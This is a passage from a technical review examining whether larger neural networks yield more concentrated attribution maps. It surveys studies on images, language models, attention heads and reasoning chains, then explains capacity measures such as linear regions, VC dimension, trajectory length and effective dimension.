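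Both findings can be true because Grad-CAM adds the activation maps together, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the image has only four cells. A large network has four activation maps, each active in a different cell, and all with a weight of 1:

$$(1,0,0,0)+(0,1,0,0)+(0,0,1,0)+(0,0,0,1)=(1,1,1,1).$$

Three quarters of the activation values are zero, but the heatmap is completely uniform. A small network has two maps with no zeros at all, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1:

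$$(3,1,1,1)-(1,1,1,1)=(2,0,0,0).$$

Its heatmap is concentrated on a single cell. The share of zeros describes each activation map separately, whereas the heatmap also depends on where the active cells are and how the maps combine. Only the heatmap is relevant to claim (a).

The bone-scan heatmaps are still weak evidence about the effect of network size. The large network was pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned, while the small one was trained only on bone scans. Activation sparsity also depended on the task. On whole-body scans without the head and neck, both networks had similarly sparse activations, and the large one was more accurate (AUC 0.65 versus 0.58).

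### Entropy over paths, not pixels

In *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on inputs of four random numbers between 0 and 1. The label depended only on whether the first number was greater than 0.5. The entropy they measured rose as they increased the size of the hidden layers. That entropy does not measure how concentrated an attribution map is, so the result is not direct evidence that larger networks produce less concentrated maps, although it looks like it.

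This was not attribution entropy, which describes how the scores are spread over the parts of the input. It was the entropy of the paths through which one input affects the output. The gradient along a path $p$, written $g(p)$, is the product of the derivatives at each step, and the ordinary gradient is the sum over all the paths. Path entropy measures how evenly the sizes of these contributions are spread:

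$$H_{\text{path}} = -\sum_p \frac{|g(p)|}{Z}\ln\frac{|g(p)|}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_p |g(p)|.$$

A network with one hidden layer of $h$ units has up to $h$ paths from each input to the output. If all $h$ paths contribute equally, the path entropy is $\ln h$, which is 2.3 for 10 units and 4.6 for 100. If both networks have learned to use only the first input, all the attribution falls on that input. Both maps are then perfectly concentrated, with an attribution entropy of 0, even though the larger network has higher path entropy.

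Du and colleagues expected path entropy to rise with network size and ran the experiment to check their method. They also found higher path entropy for the relevant number than for the three irrelevant ones, especially in larger networks. In BERT, a language model, path entropy rose with sentence length because more words create more paths.

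## Does the pattern appear in language models and other tasks?

Several studies compare language models of different sizes, but they mostly measure where attribution falls or how well it matches human judgement, not how concentrated it is. The closest thing to a test of claim (a) for text used very small networks, and its results are evidence against the claim.

### Concentration over tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attribution map gives each token a score, so the Gini index and attribution entropy work as they do for pixels. But entropy also depends on the length of the text, which varies widely. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed prompts that averaged 54 tokens on one benchmark and 12,374 on another. If every token had the same score, the entropy would be 3.99 for a prompt of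 the shorter length and 9.42 for one of the longer length, although neither map is concentrated.

The usual remedy is to divide the entropy by its maximum, $\ln n$ for $n$ tokens, but as with images of different sizes, this doesn't fully remove the effect of length. Suppose a model depends equally on four tokens and ignores the rest. The normalised entropy is 0.35 for the short prompt and 0.15 for the long one. The model uses four tokens in both cases, but they make up a smaller share of the long prompt. It is therefore safest to give every model the same text, and to add up the token scores within each word if the models split words differently.

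Another problem is that many models give a very large score to the first token, which is often only a marker for the start of the text. If the marker holds half the attribution in a 54-token prompt and the other tokens share the rest equally, the Gini index is 0.48 with the marker and 0 without it. Tan and colleagues leave out such markers when they scale their scores.

Concentration also depends on the output and layer being analyzed. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) counts how many different words it takes to reach a given share of the total attribution. With one gradient-based method, attribution for next-word prediction became more concentrated from the early layers to the late ones, while attribution for predicting brain recordings became less concentrated. These results are averages over several models, so they don't show whether model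 size affects concentration.

### The same mistakes at three sizes

Tan and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3, an open family of language models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They first collected the smallest model's failures on IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions. In each failed answer they found the first wrong token and paired it with an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. They then attributed the difference

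$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{right token}),$$

where $\ell$ is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token. They used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods tested on BlockMNIST. Positive relevance favours the wrong token and negative relevance favours the right one.

In one case, the prompt asked for a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, without any commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have been fine. The word "commas" in the prompt should have had negative relevance, which it clearly had in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the smallest one.

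The researchers divided each text into the instruction (such as the ban on commas), the query (the task itself) and the answer so far. The instruction's average relevance was not negative in the smallest model but was clearly negative in the two larger ones. Relevance in the query and the answer also shifted in the negative direction. In cases that the larger models corrected, all three segments had negative relevance. In cases they still got wrong, relevance hardly changed with model size.

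These shifts concern which parts of the text favour the right token. They aren't evidence of a change in concentration, because a segment's total doesn't show how relevance is spread across its tokens. If the total for a four-token instruction goes from 0 to −1, one token may hold all of it, giving a Gini index of 0.75 within the segment, or each may hold a quarter, giving an index of 0. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out within a segment.

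The shift also results partly from how the cases were selected. Tan and colleagues chose cases in which the smallest model clearly preferred the wrong token, so almost any better model would have a lower $\Delta\ell$. Because the relevance scores add up to roughly that difference, their total would tend to fall too. The sample is small, with only 21 usable IFEval failures for the smallest model.

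Further training produced a similar shift without any change in model size. The researchers followed Olmo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter model, through successive stages of training. Relevance in all three segments moved in the negative direction, and it changed most early in the stage where the model learns from example answers.

Tan and colleagues measured concentration only to compare attribution methods. Their method had an average Gini index of 0.73, with 52% of the attribution on the ten highest-scoring content tokens, compared with 0.68 and 44% for plain gradients. Taking the same measurements for each model size would have directly tested claim (a).

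They also examined 23 failures that the input maps hadn't explained, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. They traced how much relevance reached the final prediction from the first token and from the other tokens. The first token's contribution generally shrank as the models grew. In their example, a maths problem, its average size across layers fell from 0.145 in the smallest model to 0.041 in the largest. They suggest that larger models rely less on the first token as a shortcut.

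However, the other tokens' contribution in that problem also fell, from 0.246 to 0.074. The first token's share of the combined contribution was 37% in the smallest model and 36% in the largest, so almost no relevance shifted from the first token to the others. Such a shift would probably have made the attribution less concentrated, because it would have spread one token's relevance over many.

### Agreement with human highlights

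*The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of attribution across language model sizes. It covers four versions of DeBERTaV3, a text classifier, with 22 million to 304 million parameters, all small by current standards. The researchers computed LIME scores for each version on 100 examples from each of three datasets.

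Two of the datasets include words that people highlighted as important. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. CoS-e has commonsense questions with five possible answers. The researchers compared the highlights with the model's top-scoring tokens by dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. They also measured comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's confidence falls when they remove the top tokens.

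| Model | e-SNLI, overlap | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | CoS-e, overlap | CoS-e, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.282 | 0.726 | 0.233 | 0.304 |
| Small | 0.259 | 0.724 | 0.231 | 0.316 |
| Base | 0.254 | 0.764 | 0.235 | 0.356 |
| Large | 0.256 | 0.778 | 0.230 | 0.391 |

Accuracy rose with model size, from 92.0% to 93.2% on e-SNLI and from 33.1% to 37.8% on CoS-e, but the attributions didn't agree more with the words people highlighted. This doesn't support part (b) of the claim, that larger models concentrate on the informative regions, although the highlights may leave out words that carry evidence.

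The overlap can't be used to test part (a). Heyen and colleagues selected a fixed share of the tokens, 19% on e-SNLI and 26% on CoS-e, so the overlap depends only on how the tokens rank, as Relevance Rank Accuracy does for images.

Comprehensiveness is more relevant because it should rise if a few tokens matter more to the larger models. The largest model scored highest on all three datasets. Its lead over the smallest was clearer on CoS-e than on e-SNLI, where it was only about twice the standard error of either score. The increase may partly reflect confidence, because a more confident model's predicted probability can fall further when tokens are removed. The score also combines the effects of removing 10%, 30% and 50% of the tokens, so it doesn't show whether the first few tokens caused most of the fall.

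Two other papers also compare which tokens matter in models of different sizes. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) found that proper nouns were more informative than other kinds of word for three language models, but less so for the smallest. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) found that the highest-scoring words clustered at the beginning and end of the text. The two peaks were about equal in GPT-2, while in the larger Phi-2 and Llama-2 the first peak was at least as high as the second. These three models come from different families, so the difference may be unrelated to size.

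### One head, one token

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pass information between tokens through components called attention heads. A head gives each token a score $a_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $s_i$ that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average information from the tokens. In trained models, many heads put nearly all their weight on a single token. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) showed that training can cause this concentration even when the task doesn't require it.

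They analysed a simplified model with one head and two classes. Let $u_i$ measure how strongly the information from token $i$ supports the correct class. In an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps, the two quantities change at the rates

$$\dot a_i = \gamma\, s_i\Big(u_i - \sum_j s_j u_j\Big), \qquad \dot u_i = c\,\gamma\, s_i,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\gamma$ is a positive factor that shrinks as the model's errors shrink. By the first equation, a token with above-average support gains score. By the second, a token with more weight gains support faster. Each effect strengthens the other, so a small initial lead keeps growing. Varre and colleagues proved that one token's weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0. If the model has to match a numerical target instead of choosing a class, $\gamma$ shrinks so quickly that the weights generally become only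 partly concentrated.

To see how this affects predictions, they trained small transformers to sort sequences of tokens into four classes. Each class had its own vocabulary, so any single token identified the class. They then swapped the most-attended tokens between two sequences from different classes and checked whether the predictions changed to match the new tokens. With one layer and one head, the swap easily reversed the prediction, even though all the other tokens still indicated the original class.

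The swap worked less often when the network had more heads or a second layer. Each head still concentrated on few tokens, but the tokens differed between heads. For example, if a model's only head relies on one token out of ten, the attribution entropy is 0. If four heads each rely on a different token and contribute equally, the normalised entropy is 0.60, although each head is as concentrated as before.

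This result counts against claim (a), because the networks with more heads or layers depended less on any single token. But it only partly tests the effect of size. These networks appear to follow the usual transformer design, in which the heads divide up a fixed width, so adding heads doesn't add parameters. Only the second layer clearly makes the network larger. The researchers also measured the effect of swapping one token rather than computing attribution maps. Extra heads and layers might have a different effect on a task where several tokens have to be read together.

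Varre and colleagues also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models trained with matching settings and computing power. One used softmax attention and the other used sigmoid attention, which sets each token's weight separately. The softmax model's heads put a much larger share of their attention on a single token. This shows that at least one kind of concentration can change a great deal without a change in model size, although attention weights aren't attribution scores.

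### Attribution over reasoning steps

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much each step in such a chain depends on the prompt and on earlier steps. They removed earlier parts one at a time and recorded how much less likely the model became to produce the later step. From these scores they computed a normalised entropy for each step.

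Three of the four models tested have 8 billion parameters and the fourth has 14 billion. DS-Qwen3-8B generally gave the most diffuse attributions, followed by Qwen3-8B. DS-Llama-8B and the larger DS-Qwen-14B gave more concentrated ones. Size can't explain the differences among the three 8-billion-parameter models. Two of them, DS-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-8B, share an architecture and differ only in their training.

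Chain length may explain part of the pattern. DS-Qwen3-8B wrote the longest chains and DS-Qwen-14B the shortest, and Wei and colleagues say that normalising the entropy only partly corrects for this. A long chain may also state the same fact several times, so removing one copy has little effect. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average score was 0.047 for DS-Qwen3-8B and 0.226 for DS-Qwen-14B. When the real effects are small, noise makes up more of each score and could make the attribution look more diffuse. Computing every model's attributions on the same chains would remove the difference in length.

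Text classifiers of similar size also differ. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tests how much four models with 110 to 160 million parameters gain from words outside the passages that people marked as evidence. BERT seemed to rely on this context more than ModernBERT did, but part of the difference may come from how each model reacts when the context is missing.

### Protein models

Attribution concentration could be measured the same way in protein models, with amino acids in place of tokens, but comparisons of model size don't necessarily include it. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) compares the 8-million and 650-million-parameter versions of ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, by testing how well each model's internal features detect known protein properties. With the paper's own method, the smaller model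 scored higher on structural properties such as helices (0.75 against 0.70 on average), and the larger one scored higher on binding and catalytic sites (0.80 against 0.77). These scores measure what information the models hold internally, not how many amino acids a prediction depends on, so they can't support or contradict claim (a).

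## What is expressive capacity, and how is it measured?

The proposed explanation is about expressive capacity, the range of functions an architecture can represent, but the studies so far mostly compare networks by their number of parameters. Parameter count is only a rough guide to capacity, because two networks with the same count can differ greatly in capacity depending on whether the parameters add width or depth.

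Some parameters also add no expressive capacity. In the function $f(x) = abx$, only the product $ab$ matters, so the two parameters can express no more functions than one could. ReLU networks have a similar redundancy. If we double the weights and bias going into a hidden unit and halve the weights coming out of it, the network computes the same function.

Researchers have therefore developed more direct measures of capacity. The easiest to work out by hand is the number of linear regions.

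### Twenty units, 21 pieces or 1,024

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, so with one input and one output its graph consists of straight segments. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar et al., 2014) defines a linear region as a connected part of the input space, as large as possible, on which the function is linear. With one input, each segment corresponds to one region.

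Suppose the network has a single hidden layer of 20 units. Each unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx + b)$, which bends at one point, where $wx + b = 0$. The output is a weighted sum of the units, so it can bend at no more than 20 points and has at most 21 segments.

Now arrange the same 20 units in ten layers of two. Both networks have exactly 61 parameters, counting weights and biases, but the deep one can produce many more segments. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, showed this with a function often called the tent map, which needs only two ReLU units:

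$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac12\big) = \begin{cases} 2x & 0 \le x \le \tfrac12 \\ 2 - 2x & \tfrac12 \le x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

The first layer computes $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$. The sum $2h_1 - 4h_2$ doesn't need a unit of its own, because every unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs anyway. The second layer can therefore apply the tent map to the result of the first:

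$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1 - 4h_2), \qquad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2h_1 - 4h_2 - \tfrac12\big).$$

The combination $2g_1 - 4g_2$ then equals

$$T(T(x)) = \begin{cases} 4x & 0 \le x \le \tfrac14 \\ 2 - 4x & \tfrac14 \le x \le \tfrac12 \\ 4x - 2 & \tfrac12 \le x \le \tfrac34 \\ 4 - 4x & \tfrac34 \le x \le 1. \end{cases}$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to ½, the first tent map rises from 0 to 1, so the second traces a complete tent. As $x$ goes from ½ to 1, the first falls back to 0 and the second traces another. Each further layer doubles both the number of segments and their steepness. After ten layers there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ segments between 0 and 1, with slopes alternating between 1,024 and −1,024. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units, and more than 3,000 parameters, to compute the same function.

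Telgarsky's general explanation is that adding two piecewise linear functions gives at most the sum of their numbers of pieces, whereas feeding one into the other can multiply those numbers. Extra width adds functions together, and extra depth feeds one into another.

This difference can determine whether a network can do a task. For example, the ten-layer tent network correctly classifies 1,024 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 whose labels alternate from each point to the next. By Telgarsky's bound, any function with only 21 segments misclassifies at least 30% of them.

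However, the advantage of depth depends on how we measure a network's size. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses a norm, which is based on the magnitude of the weights, instead of the number of units. The norm needed to produce the 1,024-segment zigzag grows exponentially with the number of folds at any depth, so a deep network has little or no advantage by this measure.

### Folding the plane

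With two inputs, each unit in the first layer bends the function along a line in the plane. Twenty lines divide the plane into at most $1 + 20 + 190 = 211$ regions. In general, one hidden layer of $n$ units with $n_0$ inputs creates at most $\sum_{j=0}^{n_0}\binom{n}{j}$ regions.

For a network with $L$ hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$, each at least $n_0$, Montúfar and colleagues proved that the maximum is at least

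$$(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_{L-1})^{n_0}\left[1 + n_L + \binom{n_L}{2} + \dots + \binom{n_L}{n_0}\right].$$

Here $p_i$ is $n_i/n_0$ rounded down to a whole number. Two layers of ten units with two inputs can therefore produce at least $25 \times 56 = 1{,}400$ regions. The proof works like folding a sheet of paper before cutting it. The first layer folds part of the plane into a stack of 25 squares. The second layer cuts the stack along ten lines, so each of the 25 squares is divided into the same 56 regions when the sheet is unfolded.

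For a fixed input dimension, the maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. It cannot exceed $2^N$ for $N$ hidden units, because each unit is either on or off, and the network is linear as long as none of them switches.

### Counting the points a network can label

VC dimension is an older measure of capacity, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. An architecture *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of assigning the labels 0 and 1 to them, some setting of its parameters produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. For example, the rule "label $x$ as 1 if it exceeds a threshold" shatters any single point. No threshold labels the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0, so the rule can't shatter two points and its VC dimension is 1.

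Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, worked out how this number grows for ReLU networks. If $d(W, L)$ is the largest VC dimension possible with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers, there are constants $c$ and $C$ such that

$$c\,WL\log(W/L) \;\le\; d(W, L) \;\le\; C\,WL\log W.$$

For realistic networks, VC dimension can grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, $W$, times the number of layers, with an extra logarithmic factor. The placement of the parameters also seems to matter, because the upper bound is higher when more of them are near the input. If the units output only 0 or 1, the maximum VC dimension instead grows as $W \log W$, regardless of depth.

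To prove the lower bound, Bartlett and colleagues designed a network that stores the labels as binary digits in its first-layer weights. The later layers read out the digit for each input. Training is unlikely to produce anything like this in an image classifier, but such a network still counts toward VC dimension, which is defined over all possible parameter settings.

### How far the output travels

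Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed trajectory length. Move the input along a curve $x(t)$ and measure the length of the path that the output $F(x(t))$ traces:

$$\ell = \int_0^1 \left\lVert \frac{d}{dt} F(x(t)) \right\rVert dt.$$

In the ten-layer tent network, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 makes the output cross the same interval 1,024 times, so an input path of length 1 gives an output path of length 1,024.

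Raghu and colleagues reported that in networks with random weights, the average trajectory length grows exponentially with depth, while width affects only the rate of growth. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, found that the published theorem for ReLU networks was missing a factor of 2. For a wide network with the usual starting weights, the published lower bound on the length grows by a factor of about 1.41 per layer, but the corrected factor is about 0.71, which doesn't imply growth.

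Hanin and colleagues also proved that with these starting weights and equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the output path is on average no longer than the input path, and gets slightly shorter as depth increases. Exponential growth requires larger weights. If the starting weights were 1.5 times as large, the average length would grow by a factor of 1.5 per layer, or a factor of about 58 over ten layers.

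Trajectory length depends on a network's current weights, so it changes during training. In experiments on handwritten digits, Raghu and colleagues found that training shortened the trajectories of networks that started with large weights and lengthened those of networks that started with small ones. Trajectory length is therefore closer to a measure of realised complexity (the complexity of the function a network actually computes) than of the maximum complexity its architecture could represent.

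### Counting the parameters that matter

Effective dimension takes account of redundant parameters. *The power of quantum neural networks* (Abbas, Sutter and colleagues, 2020) used it to compare quantum models with ordinary neural networks. The calculation starts from the Fisher information matrix $F(\theta)$, which describes how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its parameters $\theta$. If an eigenvalue is close to zero, moving the parameters along the corresponding eigenvector has almost no effect on the predictions.

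For a model with $n$ training examples, the effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2}{\log \kappa}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{V}\int_\Theta \sqrt{\det\big(I + \kappa \hat F(\theta)\big)}\,d\theta\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\gamma n}{2\pi \log n}.$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of all allowed parameter settings, $V$ is its volume, $\hat F$ is a rescaled version of $F$, and $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The formula is easier to read if the matrix is the same everywhere, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$. It then reduces to

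$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\log(1 + \kappa\lambda_i)}{\log \kappa}.$$

A zero eigenvalue adds nothing to this sum, and a positive one adds close to 1 when there is enough data. The sum is then roughly the number of independent ways in which changing the parameters changes the predictions. For the function $abx$, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, the sum would approach 1.

Abbas and colleagues examined ordinary networks with 40 randomly set parameters. A few eigenvalues were very large, but most were around $10^{-14}$, which is indistinguishable from zero at the computer's precision. Changing the parameters in most directions therefore had almost no effect on the predictions.

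This version averages over all parameter settings, so it doesn't depend on training. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (Abbas, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) introduced a local version that averages only over settings close to the trained one. By this measure, the larger trained networks had lower capacity, and they also had a smaller gap between their errors on training data and on new data. The measure rose when the researchers randomised the training labels.

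### What trained networks actually use

The maximum number of regions is a poor guide to the number in a typical network. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of units. Arranging the units in more layers doesn't make this average grow exponentially. At that rate, a network with ten layers of two units would have something like 20 segments, far fewer than 1,024.

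They then trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions along lines through the images. The count started close to the number of units, fell slightly early in training and then recovered. It stayed near its starting value throughout, although the networks reached 95% to 98% accuracy.

Hanin and Rolnick also took a network that computes Telgarsky's zigzag and added a little random noise to its weights and biases. Most of the segments disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a sufficiently small change to the weights never reduces the number of regions, so random weights have some chance of producing very complex functions. Both results can hold because the change may have to be tiny when each layer magnifies the previous layer's errors.

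A harder task might force a network to use more of its capacity. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) tested this in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* by training a network with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. Their theory predicts about $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions at the start of training. Memorising more labels increased the number of regions only by a small factor, until the task became too hard for the network to learn.

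Hanin and Rolnick's theorem assumes that gradients stay moderate, which training doesn't guarantee, so the claim about trained networks is supported mainly by experiments on small, fully connected networks. They expect similar results for convolutional networks but did not check the details.

More recent counts show that realised complexity can also vary widely when capacity is fixed. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained the same kind of network, with three layers of 32 units, on random points with random labels. They counted every region within a square around the data and found about 1,150 at the start of training. After 10,000 passes through the training data, the network had 3,929 regions when trained on 500 points and 68 when trained on 10,000. For comparison, the architecture's upper bound along a single line is $33^3 = 35{,}937$.

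The count of 68 regions is low because training failed to produce a useful decision boundary, not because the network found a simple solution. Random labels are also very different from the labels of photographs, where nearby images often belong to the same class.

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues suggests that a network may need many more units to train successfully than the capacity bound requires. They trained networks with three equal layers to reproduce zigzag-like functions of one input. For a function with 16 segments, the bound is five units, but the smallest network that succeeded from all three random starts had 144. For 24 segments, the bound is six units, but no network succeeded, even with 192.

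The number of regions near the training data can change late in training too. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports experiments where this number dropped fairly suddenly as the network became more resistant to adversarial attacks, while the architecture's capacity stayed the same.

### From regions to input parts

Within each region, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) uses these functions to explain individual decisions. Each function has one coefficient for each input part. The sizes of these coefficients form the gradient saliency map, but counting the regions does not record them.

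For example, the ten-layer tent network could take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. With one setting of its weights, it applies the ten tent maps to $x_1$ alone, and with another it applies them to the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both functions have 1,024 regions, but the first has a gradient of $(\pm 1024, 0)$, which puts all the attribution on $x_1$, while the second has a gradient of size 512 on each input.

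The other measures in the table also combine the effects of all inputs. Trajectory length is a partial exception, because we can choose a path that changes only one pixel.

| Measure | Depends on training? | Information about individual input parts? |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | No | No |
| Maximum number of linear regions | No | No |
| Number of regions in a trained network | Yes | No |
| Trajectory length | Yes | Only if the path changes one part alone |
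| Effective dimension | No | No |
| Local effective dimension | Yes | No |

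## Does greater capacity explain sharper maps?

None of these capacity measures shows which parts of an input a network uses, so the capacity explanation needs several steps to get from a large network to a concentrated map. Pieced together from remarks like the physicists', they are:

1. A network with more parameters can represent more functions, including ones that pick out the evidence in each image.
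2. Training uses this freedom to separate the informative parts of the input from the uninformative ones.
3. The trained network stops responding to the uninformative parts.
4. Its attribution map gives those parts scores near zero, so a small share of the image holds nearly all the attribution.

Most of the difficulty lies in the second and third steps.

The argument is most convincing when the position of the evidence varies between images. Suppose a bird can appear anywhere in a photograph. A linear classifier has one fixed weight per pixel, so its gradient saliency map is the same wherever the bird is. A larger, nonlinear network could have a gradient that is large on the bird and zero elsewhere, wherever the bird is. Ignoring the leaves and sky should also make the network more accurate, because they can only cause errors.

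### Capacity also allows noisier functions

A wider network can represent every function a narrower one can, because its extra weights can be zero. The functions it adds include noisy ones as well as selective ones, so greater capacity alone doesn't guarantee sharper maps. For example, layers that could pick out a bird could also give every background pixel the steep, alternating slopes of the tent map.

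A concentrated map does not always need much capacity. Even a linear model can represent the function $f(x) = x_1$, which puts all the attribution on one pixel. Extra capacity matters when the informative pixels differ from image to image. Shah and colleagues tested a case like this, and their network with 10,000 hidden units still spread its attribution over every position where the evidence could appear.

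### Do networks learn which pixels matter?

The best support for the second step comes from research on how networks choose features. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training gives more weight to whatever most influences the output. For the first layer, with weights $W$, and for $n$ training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, their proposal is

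$$W^\top W \;\propto\; \frac1n \sum_{p=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_p)\, \nabla f(x_p)^\top .$$

The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product. Its $i$th diagonal entry is the average squared derivative of the output with respect to pixel $i$, so the diagonal is an average of squared gradient saliency maps. The $i$th diagonal entry on the left is the sum of the squared weights leaving pixel $i$. For example, if a network with two input pixels has the gradient $(2, 0)$ on one image and $(2, 1)$ on another, the diagonal on the right is $(4, \tfrac12)$. The sum of the squared weights should then be eight times as large for the first pixel as for the second.

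Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved this only in restricted settings, such as a first layer that starts at zero and trains on a single example, but it also held approximately in their experiments. Across 121 tabular classification tasks, the median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85.

They also trained two fully connected networks with the same architecture to detect glasses in photographs of faces. They trained every layer of one network and left the first layer of the other at its random starting weights. Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but only the fully trained network developed first-layer weights that picked out the area around the glasses, and it made far fewer mistakes on new photographs.

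Two experiments give good evidence that networks can learn to favour a small part of the input, but that part may not be the right one. A network that detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy relied on the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person lowered its accuracy by 3.7%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2%, to slightly above chance. Another network learned to classify photographs of trucks and planes by relying only on a small star added to each photograph, whose colour gave away the class.

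Another experiment casts doubt on the third step, that a trained network stops responding to uninformative pixels. The researchers trained new networks of the same design on only the 2% of pixel values that the original networks' first layer weighted most heavily. In many settings, the new networks were more accurate than the originals. If the originals had stopped responding to the other 98%, removing those values should have had little effect on accuracy.

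The average gradient outer product also combines all the training images into one map. This works well for the faces, where the eyes and mouth are in roughly the same place in each image. But when a bird can appear anywhere in a photograph, the average will be broad even if the map for each photograph is tightly focused on the bird.

### Width can help or hinder

Extra width can help training find the relevant inputs. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) studies sparse parity, a task in which each input is a string of bits and the label depends on whether a few hidden positions contain an even or odd number of ones. Wider networks needed fewer examples to learn this task. The paper describes width as a parallel search, because a network with more units is more likely to include one whose random starting weights suit the hidden positions.

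Suppose each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being suitable. A network with 100 units then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one suitable unit, while a network with 5,000 units has a 99% chance.

This fits the capacity argument, but the larger network's advantage may disappear once both networks succeed. If both compute the parity correctly for every possible input, they depend on exactly the same bits. The larger network was more likely to find the solution, but it doesn't use fewer inputs.

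Extra width can also make feature learning unnecessary. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\phi(w_j \cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinear step and the weights start at random values of ordinary size. If training moves every $w_j$ by a small amount $\delta$ in a helpful direction, the $m$ small effects add up to a change of about $\sqrt m\,\delta$ in the output. To change the output by 1, a network with 100 units has to move its weights by about 0.1, but one with a million units has to move them by only about 0.001.

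The very wide network can therefore fit the data while its first layer stays almost as it was at the start, with no preference for any pixel. In this kernel regime, training only finds the best way to combine features that the random starting weights already fixed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that, with this kind of initialization, more width increases what a network can represent but reduces its ability to learn features. This is a direct problem for the capacity argument, which assumes that the two increase together.

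They also separated the ability to fit data from feature learning by using a kernel machine, a classical method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. They trained it, used its average gradient outer product to reweight the pixels, and repeated the process. On photographs with the added star, test accuracy was only 55.8% in the first round and rose to 100% as the reweighting came to favour the star. Training accuracy was 100% from the first round, so the shift towards a few pixels came from the reweighting and not from any new ability to fit.

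Researchers now use this method, the recursive feature machine, for tasks such as monitoring and steering AI models. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) analyses a linear version, in which the reweighting depends on the data, the noise level and the strength of regularisation.

It is unclear how many practical networks are in the kernel regime. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a network with 65,536 hidden units and found that its largest gradient on the training data grew 40-fold. So even this very wide network moved far from its starting point.

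### What would an ideal classifier ignore?

A theoretical result suggests that a good classifier should stop responding to the background. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) studied the Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class given the image. They divided each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which doesn't, and proved that this classifier's gradient lies entirely on the signal.

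The reason is easiest to see when the classes are equally common and the distractor $d$ is independent of both the class $y$ and the signal $s$. The probability of an image in class $y$ is then $p(s \mid y)\,p(d)$, so

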